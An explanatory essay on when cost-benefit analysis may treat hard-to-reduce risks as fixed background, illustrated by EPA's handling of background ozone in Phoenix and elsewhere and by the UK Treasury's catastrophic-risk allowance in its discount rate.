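# Treating hard-to-reduce risks as fixed background in cost-benefit analysis

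## What it means to hold a risk fixed

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with its benefits, measured in money as far as possible. Governments use it for rules on air pollution, road safety, flood defences and much else. Many of these policies are meant to lower a risk, but few can eliminate it, because some of the risk comes from causes the policy does not affect. A flood barrier, for example, does not prevent fires. Analysts often hold the risk from such causes fixed, which means they assume it will be the same whichever option the government picks and compare the options on the rest.

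Treating a hard-to-reduce risk as fixed is sometimes harmless and sometimes gives a badly wrong answer. Two terms borrowed from economics help distinguish these cases. The *elastic* part of a risk is the part whose probability a given policy, by a given actor, can change within a given period. The rest is the *inelastic* part. Most of the literature uses other terms: background risk (a risk present under every option, which the analyst holds constant), residual risk (what remains once a policy is in place) or marginal risk (what one action or product adds to a stated starting point).

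### With and without the policy

In the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines (EPA 2024), a regulation moves the economy from one settled state to another, and the analyst measures the difference between the two. The state without the regulation is the baseline. Anything that is the same in both states cancels out. Suppose that speeding kills 10 people a year on a town's roads and other causes kill 30. A speed limit that halves the speeding deaths saves five lives a year, and it would still save five if the other causes killed 300.

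A risk is held fixed if it is equal with and without the policy in each year, so even a risk that doubles every decade can be fixed. The baseline can therefore change over time. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that began grading US agencies' analyses in 2008, asks whether an agency has worked out what the world would probably look like without federal action, both now and in the future. A 2023 draft of Circular A-4, the US government's general guidance on regulatory analysis, more explicitly instructed agencies to make the baseline worsen over time if they expected the harm to worsen, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) reported. The Biden administration finalised the revision in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, according to *Guidance is not enough*, but the reasoning does not depend on the circular.

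### Splitting the hazard

The hazard rate of an event is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take some catastrophe and write its total hazard as f + e(x), where f is the inelastic part, e is the elastic part and x is the policy. Adding the two assumes that either cause is enough by itself to bring the catastrophe about. If the hazard stays constant for T years, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that time is

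P = 1 − exp(−(f + e(x))T).

The term exp(−(f + e(x))T) is the chance of getting through all T years unharmed. It shrinks as the hazard or the period grows.

Now let a policy cut e from 0.3% to 0.1% a year for ten years. The annual hazard falls by 0.2 percentage points whatever f is. The fall in the ten-year probability does depend on f:

| Inelastic hazard f, per year | Ten-year risk without the policy | Ten-year risk with it | Reduction, in percentage points |
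|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.96% | 1.00% | 1.96 |
| 0.2% | 4.88% | 2.96% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 64.30% | 63.58% | 0.72 |

An analyst who ignored a background risk of 0.2% would overstate the benefit by about 2%, far less than the usual error in estimating e. With a background risk of 10%, the analyst would overstate it nearly threefold.

If the policy moves the elastic hazard from e₀ to e₁, it reduces P by exp(−fT) × [exp(−e₁T) − exp(−e₀T)]. The bracketed term is the reduction the policy would achieve if there were no background risk, and exp(−fT) is the chance that the background causes no catastrophe during the period. Over ten years, that chance is 98% when f is 0.2% a year and 37% when f is 10%. At 10%, there is a 63% chance that a catastrophe comes in that time whatever the policy does, though the policy may delay it.

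The factor depends only on the product of f and the length of the period, so the length matters as much as the size of f, and a background risk that is negligible over ten years may dominate over a thousand. The factor is also the same for every policy that leaves f unchanged. If two such policies have the same cost, f doesn't affect which one cuts the ten-year risk more. But it can affect whether either policy is worth its cost, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

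Elasticity, in economics, is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another. Let x now stand for the amount spent on the policy. The elasticity of e is then (x/e) × (de/dx), and since f does not move with x,

elasticity of the total hazard = elasticity of e × e/(f + e).

The elasticity of the total hazard is the elasticity of the elastic part times that part's share of the total. If 1% more spending cuts the elastic part, e, by 0.5%, and e is 0.3% a year against a fixed part, f, of 0.2%, then the share is 60% and the total hazard falls by 0.3%. If f is instead 10% a year, the share is below 3% and the total falls by only about 0.015%. The extra spending removes the same amount of hazard in both cases, so a low elasticity of the total is poor evidence that a policy works badly.

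### When the fixed part matters after all

The 10% row of the table shows competing causes of loss, where the policy averts one catastrophe but another happens anyway. f also does not drop out under four other conditions. With curved utility, where each further loss hurts more than the last, a background loss changes the value of avoiding the next one. Under a shared budget, money spent on one risk can't be spent on the others. An absolute limit on tolerable risk applies to the total, so if the limit is 0.5% a year, an f of 0.4% leaves only 0.1% for all other risks. Finally, a policy can leave f unchanged today but change it later.

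Economic growth may be an example of that delayed effect. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider technologies that could end civilisation. Faster progress may raise the annual risk in the short run, but it shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. They conclude that faster progress across all sectors typically lowers the chance of such a catastrophe ever happening, barring extreme policy failures or cases where the speed itself is dangerous. An analysis that held the later hazard at its present level would leave out this reduction in risk.

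Competing causes can change an estimate enormously when the period is long. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what the world would get for $250 billion spent on biosecurity, if the money cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by one per cent of its existing level. They assumed a population of ten billion that would otherwise last a million years. With a biological risk of 2% per century, the programme cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that humanity could die out in other ways as well. He wrote the total risk per century as r = b + n, with b for biological and n for all other catastrophes, and let the programme act on b alone. The expected gain, in years of life, is then

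10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b)).

The gain falls roughly with the square of r, because r appears twice in the denominator. A high r shortens the future and makes it less likely that anyone will be alive in later centuries to benefit from the lower biological risk. If r is 20%, which is close to several published estimates, the expected future shrinks from 10,000 centuries to about four, and the cost per year of life rises from 12.5 cents to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $250. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities.

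The objection's arithmetic is sound, but its force depends on whether r stays high. When Thorstad sets r at 1% a century, his figures for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two lower estimates of biological risk barely differ from the originals. A 20% risk that falls to almost nothing within a few centuries would also leave a long future to protect, a possibility that Thorstad mostly sets aside. Judging the objection therefore requires a forecast about n that no biosecurity expert is in a position to make.

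Background risk also affects what people will pay for safety, though the findings seem at first to conflict. Willingness to pay is the most that a person or society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) discusses a forced game of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. A rational player should do the opposite, because with three bullets left the player has an even chance of being "dead anyway", and money is worth less to someone who dies than to someone who survives. In the paper's numerical example, a person with wealth of 50 pays 15.7 to cut a 25% risk of death by 6.25 points. Changing the starting risk to 75% in the same equations raises the payment to about 25.5.

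Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that a background risk of death has the opposite effect. Under reasonable assumptions about attitudes to wealth and bequests, it lowers the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of one expected death avoided, inferred from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. The reduction is negligible when the background risk is small and substantial when it is large. The two results are compatible because the roulette player pays to cut the total chance of dying by a full one-sixth. Someone who removes one cause of death among several gets less than the full reduction, because another cause may kill them. Governments should not treat the dead-anyway effect as a reason to spend more. Pratt and Zeckhauser would exclude it from public decisions, because the money comes from everyone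 and most of those people will survive to bear the loss.

People's responses to a policy also complicate holding a risk fixed. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, an early version of work by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, starts from the observation that "an individual cannot die twice". Guarding against a distant cause of death makes little sense when a nearer one is likely to come first, so a programme against the nearer one gives people a reason to protect themselves against the rest. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that judging a vaccination or screening programme only by its target disease may significantly understate its effect. *Why Are There Social Gradients in Preventative Health Behavior* applies similar reasoning to poverty, arguing that people who face more unavoidable harm gain less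 from looking after their health and so do less of it. In both cases, the analyst's f depends partly on other people's choices, which the policy may change.

### Fixed for whom, and for how long

Whether a risk is inelastic depends on the actor, the policy and the period, so anyone who calls a risk inelastic has to name all three. A driver has to take ice on the road as given, but the council can send out a gritting lorry. A policy of gritting won't reduce the risk from drunk drivers, though police stops can. A council planning for one winter has to accept the bends in the road, but over twenty years it could straighten them. One study may therefore be right to hold a hazard constant even if the next study should vary it.

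Thorstad's paper discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 put an immense value on cutting the risk of human extinction by one hundred-millionth, assuming that humanity could otherwise last a billion years. The risk here is cumulative, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole span. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average less than about two in a million over ten million centuries. People alive today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they cannot affect most of the cumulative risk, so a cut that looks tiny may be impossible for them to make.

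### Smaller losses instead of smaller chances

Even when nobody can lower the probability of a loss, spending may still reduce its size. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which is spending that lowers its size but not its probability. *Prevention and Precaution*, a 2025 survey of the field by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, still uses these terms.

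*The impact of health insurance on self-protection of Chinese rural residents* sets out the self-protection model for illness. A person starts with an "endowed" probability of falling sick, which spending can lower. The best amount to spend is the amount at which the gain from lowering that probability further equals the cost of having less income, whether sick or well. In the inelastic case, where spending does not change the probability, the gain is zero and so is the best amount to spend. The model is less helpful in other cases. Bleichrodt (2022), in *The prevention puzzle*, notes that fifty years of research have drawn few clear predictions for policy from it.

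Self-insurance cannot help after a disaster that leaves nobody alive. For lesser disasters, spending on prevention affects how much a country must set aside each year for self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire 2008) illustrates this with an island where every flood does the same damage and the island wants a fixed store of food ready for each one. Without dikes, the island floods every other year and must save the whole store in the one dry year between floods. Six-foot dikes reduce flooding to one year in six, so the island can save a fifth of the store in each of the five dry years. Fifteen-foot dikes reduce flooding to one year in eleven, so it needs to save only a tenth in each dry year.

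So dikes make the stockpile cheaper, and a government that plans the two separately will overlook that saving. Ihori and McGuire show that if a country can insure itself at a fair price and does not coordinate self-insurance (the stockpile) with self-protection (the dikes), self-insurance drives spending on self-protection down to nothing. The officials in charge of the food store may be right that they cannot change how often the island floods, but the island still ends up with no dikes.

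## Background ozone in US air-quality standards

Ground-level ozone inflames the lungs and aggravates asthma. It forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, which come mainly from cars, power plants and solvents. Vegetation and wildfires emit them too, some ozone drifts in from abroad, and some mixes down from the stratosphere. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a national limit on ozone, but it has no authority over foreign factories and cannot control ozone from the stratosphere. It has therefore had to estimate how much ozone domestic rules could remove from American air (the elastic part) and how much would remain under any rule.

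The US ozone limit has been 70 parts per billion (ppb), or 0.070 parts per million (ppm), since 2015. A place meets it if its "design value" is no higher than 70 ppb. EPA calculates the design value by averaging each year's fourth-highest daily eight-hour average over three years.

### From policy-relevant background to US background

EPA first used *policy-relevant background*, the ozone that would be present if the United States, Canada and Mexico had no man-made emissions. It treated Canadian and Mexican emissions as controllable because agreements with those countries might reduce them. It later switched to *US background*, the ozone that would be present if only the United States had no man-made emissions. US background is higher because it includes ozone from Canadian and Mexican sources.

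Nobody can measure either quantity directly, because American monitors also pick up American pollution. EPA reportedly estimated policy-relevant background at 0.04 ppm in its 1996 review and at 0.015 to 0.035 ppm in its 2006 review. The earlier estimate used readings from remote monitoring stations and the later one used a global model of the atmosphere, so the drop is not evidence that the air had changed.

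### Zero-out modelling

The usual way to estimate background is to run an air-quality model twice:

1. Modellers divide the air into a grid of boxes and feed in a season's weather and emissions. A global model supplies the air that enters at the edges. The model then computes the ozone in each box, hour by hour.
2. They compare the results with monitor readings to see how well the model performs.
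3. They run the model again with the same weather but with the controllable emissions set to zero. For US background, that means all man-made emissions in the United States. The ozone left in the second run is the background.
4. Since the model never matches the monitors exactly, they usually scale its output to the real readings. One way is to multiply the measured ozone by the ratio of the second run to the first.

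Modellers can also remove foreign emissions and keep domestic ones. The Maricopa Association of Governments, a regional body for the Phoenix area, did this in 2025, and EPA's proposed ruling on Phoenix (2025) reports the results. Phoenix's design value for 2021 to 2023 was 80 ppb. Removing man-made foreign emissions lowered the estimate to 70 ppb, a foreign contribution of 10 ppb. The association also used source apportionment, which keeps all emissions in the model and labels ozone by origin as it forms. Subtracting the foreign share gave 66 ppb, a contribution of 14 ppb. The results differ because ozone formation isn't proportional to emissions, so when one source is removed, the remaining pollutants may form ozone more efficiently.

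Earlier EPA modelling divided Phoenix's 2018 to 2020 ozone design value of 79 ppb into 27.0 ppb from natural sources, 38.3 from US emissions, 8.5 from foreign emissions and 5.1 from a mixture of US and foreign emissions. US background in Phoenix was therefore between 35.5 and 40.6 ppb, depending on how much of the mixed portion is counted as background. This range reflects only the uncertainty in dividing the mixture, and excludes errors in the weather, emissions data or chemistry.

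### Counting only the risk above background

EPA's earlier risk assessments counted only the harm from ozone above policy-relevant background, on the grounds that no standard could prevent the rest. This affects the estimated benefits less than one might expect. Suppose each ppb of ozone causes two deaths a year in a city, and a new standard lowers the average from 50 to 45 ppb.

| Level from which harm is counted | Deaths per year at 50 ppb | Deaths per year at 45 ppb | Deaths avoided | Reduction |
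|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ppb | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 25 ppb | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 40 ppb | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The standard saves ten lives in every row, so its monetary benefit is the same, but the residual risk looks very different. An official who sees ten remaining deaths may think the job is nearly done, while one who sees ninety may want to know what else could be cut.

Counting only ozone above an assumed background understates a rule's benefit if the rule brings ozone below that level. If a further rule lowers the average from 45 to 38 ppb, it prevents 14 deaths, but an analyst who starts counting at 40 ppb records only ten. If 40 ppb were the true background, no American rule could get the city to 38, so the error arises only when the background estimate is too high or when one average is used for days with very different backgrounds. The large drop in EPA's background estimate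 between 1996 and 2006 suggests that this was a real danger.

For the review that ended in 2015, EPA stopped subtracting background ozone and counted risk from all ozone, down to a concentration of zero. Studies of whole populations had found no clear threshold below which ozone was harmless, and people breathe ozone from every source at once.

The evidence that mattered most to the 2015 standard makes background ozone even harder to subtract. According to EPA's *Integrated Review Plan for the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2024), the agency gave the most weight to experiments in which volunteers exercised while breathing a known concentration of ozone. At 73 ppb, healthy adults had weaker lung function and more respiratory symptoms. At 60 ppb, the loss of lung function was much smaller, and the studies reported no increase in symptoms. EPA then estimated how many children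 would breathe at least 60, 70 or 80 ppb during exertion, counting background ozone in those concentrations. If harm rises faster at high concentrations, the damage done by an extra 10 ppb of ozone from American emissions depends on how much other ozone is already there.

### Murray Energy v. EPA

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set its main standard at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that this wording bars the agency from considering cost. Companies and several states objected to the 2015 standard, arguing that background made it unattainable in parts of the country. They said the law couldn't demand the impossible, so EPA had acted arbitrarily by ignoring background when it chose 70 ppb. EPA replied that the Act did not let it consider background at that stage, and that the Act's exceptions would help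 places that failed to meet the standard for reasons outside their control.

In *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the D.C. Circuit sided with EPA on this point. The court began with the text of the Act. Under the challengers' reading, if background ozone somewhere in the country exceeded the healthy level, EPA would have to set the national standard at that higher, unhealthy level. For example, if a mountain valley had a background of 75 ppb, a limit that the valley could meet would also permit 75 ppb in Chicago, even if Chicago could achieve a lower level.

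The judges also pointed out that Congress had foreseen the difficulty and dealt with it in enforcement. The Act has exceptions for places that would meet the standard without foreign emissions, for rural areas that contribute little to their own ozone, and for exceptional events, such as wildfires, that nobody could reasonably prevent. These provisions would make little sense if the standard itself already allowed for background. The states complained that the exceptions were harder to use than EPA made out. The judges replied that, even so, Congress had chosen to account for background in enforcement rather than in the standard.

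Houston had argued in 1981 that natural ozone prevented it from meeting the standard then in force, and the same court had held that attainability was irrelevant to setting a standard. The companies argued that this precedent did not apply because it concerned a single city, whereas background ozone now affected many areas. The judges found no basis for that distinction in the Act or in their earlier decisions.

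EPA may consider background ozone when it chooses the level of a standard, but not to justify an unhealthy one. Its *Review of the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2020) cites a 2002 decision that allows the agency to consider how close a level comes to peak background when it chooses among levels that the health evidence already supports.

### What background does to the costs

When EPA tightens a standard, it also publishes a cost-benefit analysis, because a presidential order requires one for major rules. EPA's administrator may not use the analysis to choose the limit, but it informs Congress and the public, and it should account for background ozone. If harm is proportional to ozone, the background level largely cancels out when the health benefits are calculated.

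Background ozone affects the cost of meeting a standard. To get from 79 to 70 ppb through domestic cuts alone, Phoenix would have had to eliminate 9 of the 38 to 43 ppb that came from American emissions, or between a fifth and a quarter. If the background had been 10 ppb higher and the total the same, Phoenix would have had to eliminate around 30% of the American part. Since regulators tend to use the cheapest measures first, each ppb of reduction would probably have cost more.

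### Relief for places that fail

The exception for foreign emissions has recently become much more important. Phoenix missed its August 2024 deadline for meeting the standard, which would normally have moved it from "moderate" to "serious" on EPA's scale and brought stricter permits for industry. In March 2026 EPA decided that Phoenix would have met the standard without foreign emissions and left it at "moderate". The Earthjustice *Petition for Review*, filed on behalf of the Sierra Club and three other groups, asks a federal appeals court to review that decision. EPA proposed similar relief for the Salt Lake City area in April 2026.

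The margin in Phoenix was narrow. EPA drops the decimals from a design value, so anything below 71 ppb passes. The zero-out estimate was 70 ppb, and EPA's own earlier modelling gave 70.5 ppb for 2018 to 2020. An error of 1 ppb could have reversed either result, and the two methods used in 2025 differed by 4 ppb. Source apportionment gave Phoenix a wider margin. So did a zero-out run that produced an estimate of 65 ppb by excluding 31 days because of possible wildfire smoke, but whether to exclude those days is itself a decision about what counts as background.

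A better model would still leave open who should make the cuts, because removing 10 ppb of either foreign or American ozone would have brought Phoenix down to 70 ppb. EPA used to ask a state to show that it would have missed the standard even with the local controls the law required. EPA's Phoenix proposal dropped that test, although the state must still adopt the controls that apply to a "moderate" area. Dropping it seems a more serious weakness than the modelling error. A city can now win relief by treating foreign ozone as fixed, without showing that the available local cuts would have been too small, and Phoenix's residents still breathe air at 80 ppb.

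### Background depends on who is acting

EPA's national modelling also estimated each state's contribution. At the five worst sites in the Phoenix area, Arizona's own emissions accounted for about 16 of the 80 ppb. To reach 70 ppb alone, Arizona would need to eliminate about three-fifths of the ozone it causes. The federal government can also regulate emissions from California, the largest contributor among the other states, but California accounts for only about 2 ppb. Reaching 70 ppb would still require eliminating more than half of the ozone that the two states cause.

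A state official told Urban Milwaukee, in *Bill Would Let Wisconsin Blame Other States For Its Smog Problem* (2026), that Wisconsin sources produce only about 10% of the ozone in the state's counties that fail the standard, while Illinois and Indiana produce about 35%. Four Republican members of Congress have proposed letting a state avoid the "nonattainment" label for an area if it can show that the area would comply without outside pollution. A lawyer for an environmental group objected that the bill would leave the air just as dirty. Ozone from Illinois is background to Wisconsin, but the Clean Air Act lets EPA make upwind states cut pollution that harms their neighbours. The Supreme Court has put the latest rule of that kind on hold, and the Trump administration is rolling it back. If national policy also treated Illinois's emissions as fixed, nobody would be responsible for reducing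 them.

Wisconsin is making a related argument in court, that EPA ignored out-of-state sources when it reclassified the Milwaukee area as "serious". According to the National Law Review's *Expansion and Development in Southeast Wisconsin Will Once Again Be Limited*, the judges let the "serious" rating take effect again on 24 November 2026 while the case continues. Under that rating, a plant counts as a major source if it emits 50 tons a year, down from 100.

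Foreign emissions are background to an American rule, much as foreign AI developers are background to a national AI law, but a treaty with the source countries could reduce those emissions. In Phoenix, the ozone that such a treaty could have reduced amounted to roughly 8 to 14 ppb. The old definition of policy-relevant background made some allowance for this by excluding Canadian and Mexican emissions, though it treated Asian emissions as if they could not be reduced.

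### The current review

EPA kept the 70 ppb standard in December 2020 and agreed in 2021 to reconsider it. Its staff again favoured 70 ppb, but in June 2023 most of its scientific advisers recommended 55 to 60 ppb, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone*. That August, EPA made the reconsideration part of a new full review, and it lists the scientific assessment for that review as under way. It has since replaced the advisers with a committee drawn largely from industry and state environmental offices. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), written for the committee's July meeting, urged EPA to appoint a separate panel of ozone experts because seven members cannot cover all the science.

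The 70 ppb standard remains in force during the review. Phoenix has a background of 35.5 to 40.6 ppb, so the standard leaves about 29 to 35 ppb for ozone from American emissions. A standard of 55 ppb would leave about 14 to 20 ppb.

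## Catastrophic risk in the UK Treasury's discount rate

The UK Treasury puts a single allowance for catastrophes into the discount rate that government departments apply to all their projects. This is cruder than EPA's method of estimating background ozone separately for each city.

A discount rate is an annual percentage that sets how much less a cost or benefit counts the later it comes. At 3.5%, £103.50 next year counts the same as £100 today, after adjusting for inflation. Departments that want to spend significant public money must follow HM Treasury's manual, *The Green Book*. The Treasury last revised it on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. Until then, the manual's 3.5% rate included 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk.

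### Why a hazard works like a discount rate

Suppose a project will deliver a benefit B in year t, and each year there is a probability h that some catastrophe wipes out everything the project would have delivered from then on. The chance of reaching year t without a catastrophe is about exp(−ht), the same survival factor that appeared in the ten-year examples at the start. Discounting at a rate r multiplies the benefit by about exp(−rt). Together they give

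expected present value = B × exp(−ht) × exp(−rt) = B × exp(−(r + h)t).

Because h and r appear only as a sum, an analyst who adds the hazard to the discount rate gets the same answer as one who calculates the probability of survival year by year. The shortcut is exact only if the hazard stays the same every year, the catastrophe eliminates the entire benefit, and the project doesn't change the hazard.

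Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used the purest version of this argument. Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they will live later, but accepted that they might never exist. He therefore discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction, and discounted separately because future people will probably be richer. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, compared with 37% at 1% a year.

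### What the Treasury put into L

In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that the Treasury issued in February 2026, the rate for the first 30 years is

δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%.

Here δ is society's preference for having benefits sooner, g is the expected annual growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. When μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. L is the allowance for catastrophic risk.

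The Treasury described L as covering unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. L also included a small premium because most projects deliver more when the country is richer, which is when people need the benefits least. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) list the assumed contents of L as existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities".

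If the 1% a year represented only the risk of national ruin, it would mean a 63% chance of ruin within a century. The figure is easier to defend as a total for many kinds of risk, in which extinction accounts for very little and the chance that a particular railway or computer system stops being useful accounts for much more. But planners can reduce the risk of obsolescence by choosing a design that will be easier to adapt, so it isn't a fixed background risk.

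L, the allowance for catastrophic risk, removed about a quarter of the present value of a benefit 30 years away. At 3.5%, a benefit of £100m in year 30 is worth £35.6m today. Without L, the rate would have been 2.5% and the benefit would have been worth £47.7m. L was a larger share of the Treasury's 1.5% rate for health benefits, which consisted of 1% for L and 0.5% for impatience. The Treasury left the growth term out of that rate on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

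Like any fixed hazard, the allowance for catastrophic risk (L) can change the ranking of projects only when their benefits arrive in different years. A department choosing between £40m now and £100m in 30 years would take the money now at a discount rate of 3.5%, but wait at 2.5%.

The Treasury lowered the standard rate to 3% from year 31 and 2.5% from year 76, because the right values are uncertain that far ahead. It lowered the health rate in the same proportion, which implies an L of about 0.86% and then 0.71%. For projects longer than 50 years, departments also had to repeat the calculation without δ to show how much of the result came from impatience, but they did not have to repeat it without L.

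### When a project changes the hazard

The Treasury accepted that catastrophic risk varies between countries and let departments use other discount rates for overseas aid. The February guidance has no similar provision for a project in Britain that makes catastrophes less likely.

If the hazard of national catastrophe is 1% a year and a project would halve it, the chance of reaching year 50 without a catastrophe rises from about 61% to 78%. The expected value of any benefit that depends on the country surviving that long, whatever its source, rises by about 28%. An analyst who keeps L at 1% assumes a 61% chance both with and without the project, so the analysis omits this gain.

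The missing sum can be very large. If a group of public assets yields £1bn a year until a catastrophe happens, and the rest of the discount rate is 2.5%, their present value is £1bn/(0.025 + h), where h is the annual hazard. That is £28.6bn when the hazard is 1% and £33.3bn when it is 0.5%, so halving the hazard is worth about £4.8bn for these assets alone. With L fixed at 1%, the value is £28.6bn in both cases and the project appears to have no benefit.

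A fixed L is also badly suited to projects that reduce the harm from a catastrophe without preventing it. The rate includes h because a catastrophe would destroy a project's benefits, but a vaccine stockpile delivers most of its benefits during a pandemic. Adding a hazard to the stockpile's discount rate lowers its value because a pandemic might happen, even though that possibility is the reason to have a stockpile.

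The remedy is to keep the inelastic part of the hazard in the discount rate and move the elastic part to the estimate of benefits, where the analyst can give it one value with the project and another without. If 0.3 points of a 1% hazard are elastic, the analyst would discount at 3.2% and multiply the benefits in year t by exp(−0.003t) in the case without the project. With a project that removed the elastic part entirely, the analyst would not reduce the benefits. Freeman and Groom note that any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to expected benefits that gives the same present value. Moving the elastic part therefore doesn't change the present value of a project that doesn't affect the hazard, such as a village bypass, and a department planning one can skip this step.

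### The 2026 review

In December 2025 the Treasury appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the discount rate. According to their technical annexes, the Treasury asked them, among other things, whether L still correctly accounted for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk. They reported on 30 June 2026 and recommended a standard rate of 3% for the first 30 years. This is the sum of a 2% risk-free rate, which applies to a benefit that is certain to arrive whatever happens to the economy, and a 1% premium for the risk of the average public project.

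| Part of the rate | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth (μ × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment to fit other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| L | 1%, mainly for catastrophes | 1%, for project risk |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure of 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom thought 1.5% was more realistic, but they also raised μ, which offset most of the reduction. Their formula gives a risk-free rate of 1.875%. They raised this to 2% after comparing it with a survey of experts and users, other countries' guidance, and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, which was slightly above 2%.

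The other changes to the risk-free part cancel out, so the new adjustment for rare disasters, −0.5%, accounts for the entire half-point fall in the total. Freeman and Groom consider anything from −1% to zero plausible for that adjustment.

### Why unavoidable disasters lower the risk-free rate

The risk of disaster reduces the discount rate in the new formula, whereas L increased it, because the two adjustments concern different situations. The hazard in the first derivation destroys the benefit. The rare disasters in the new formula, which include deep recessions, leave people alive but much poorer, so a benefit that still arrives is worth more to them than it would be in a normal year.

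A household that fears redundancy behaves similarly. It may be unable to make redundancy less likely, but it will save money even at a low interest rate. Economists call this precautionary saving, a form of self-insurance. A country that fears a slump also has reason to accept a lower return on investments that will pay out whether or not the slump comes.

The size of the effect depends on how bad the disaster is and how much more people value an extra pound after it. Let p be the probability of a disaster next year and d the share of consumption that everyone would lose. An extra pound is then worth m times its normal value, where

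m = (1 − d)^(−μ).

If people lose 40% of their consumption and μ is 1.25, m is about 1.89. With a 1% chance of such a disaster, a guaranteed pound next year is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.89 = 1.0089 times its value if no disaster could happen. The risk-free rate therefore falls by about 0.9 percentage points. Roughly 0.5 points of this fall arise because the disaster lowers average consumption, which a good growth forecast would already include. The other 0.4 points are precautionary and arise because a pound gains value faster and faster as people get poorer.

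The same calculation covers benefits that a disaster alters. Let k be the benefit during the disaster as a multiple of the benefit in a normal year. A forecast benefit of £1 is then worth (1 − p) + pkm, and the possibility of disaster changes the discount rate by about

p(1 − km).

With the figures above, the results are:

| Benefit during the disaster, compared with a normal year (k) | Change in the discount rate, in percentage points |
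|---|---|
| None | +1.00 |
| 60% | −0.14 |
| The same | −0.89 |
| Double | −2.79 |

When the disaster destroys the whole benefit, the discount rate rises by the full hazard, as in the first derivation. Extinction belongs in that row of the table because it leaves nobody to receive the benefit. The disaster should lower the discount rate for a project that would still keep more than about 53% of its normal benefit. The table's adjustments apply to forecasts of a normal year. If the analyst has already averaged the disaster into the forecast, making these adjustments would count part of the loss twice.

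Whether a disaster raises or lowers the right discount rate for a project depends on what the project would deliver during the disaster. A single positive L for catastrophes was therefore bound to be wrong for some projects, even when none of them could affect the hazard.

### L with a new meaning

Freeman and Groom kept L at 1% but changed its purpose. They would account for disasters through the new adjustment, leave individual mortality out of the rate, and put obsolescence into the forecast of each project's benefits. L would then be purely a risk premium, added to the rate because the average project delivers less when the country is poorer.

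Governments have long had an argument for charging no such premium in the Arrow–Lind theorem, which holds that a government can ignore the risk of a single project because it spreads the gains and losses over so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes this hard to support. Spreading losses protects taxpayers well when one project fails by itself, but much less when many projects do badly in the same recession.

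The size of the premium is uncertain. The standard model of consumption and risk gives a very low figure. Allowing for rare disasters raises it to between 0.3% and 0.5%, and Freeman and Groom say 0.5% is defensible once all sources of risk are included. Survey responses were closer to 1%, foreign guidance generally ranges from 0% to 2%, and Freeman and Groom's estimate from financial markets is 1.9%. They settled on 1%. With a 2% risk-free rate, £100m in year 30 would be worth £47.7m today at a premium of 0.5% and £31.7m at a premium of 1.9%. That gap is nearly three times the effect of cutting the standard rate from 3.5% to 3%, which raises the value from £35.6m to £41.2m.

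Even so, the review recommends that departments stop testing their results against other discount rates, arguing that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. One official rate makes it harder for a department to choose whichever rate favours its project, but it also hides how much of a long project's value depends on a compromise between 0.5% and 1.9%.

The new formula has no separate term for human extinction. If Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is about right, the omission matters little over 30 years and has a smaller effect than the adjustment from 1.875% to 2%. The omission would be serious if the extinction risk were 1% a year, because that would reduce the expected value of a benefit in year 30 by about a quarter.

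### A lower rate for social insurance

Some projects provide their greatest benefits when the country is in serious trouble. Freeman and Groom call these projects social insurance, and their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures to avert the largest terrorist attacks. They recommend an L of −0.5% for such projects, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%. A department would need the Treasury's explicit consent to use this rate.

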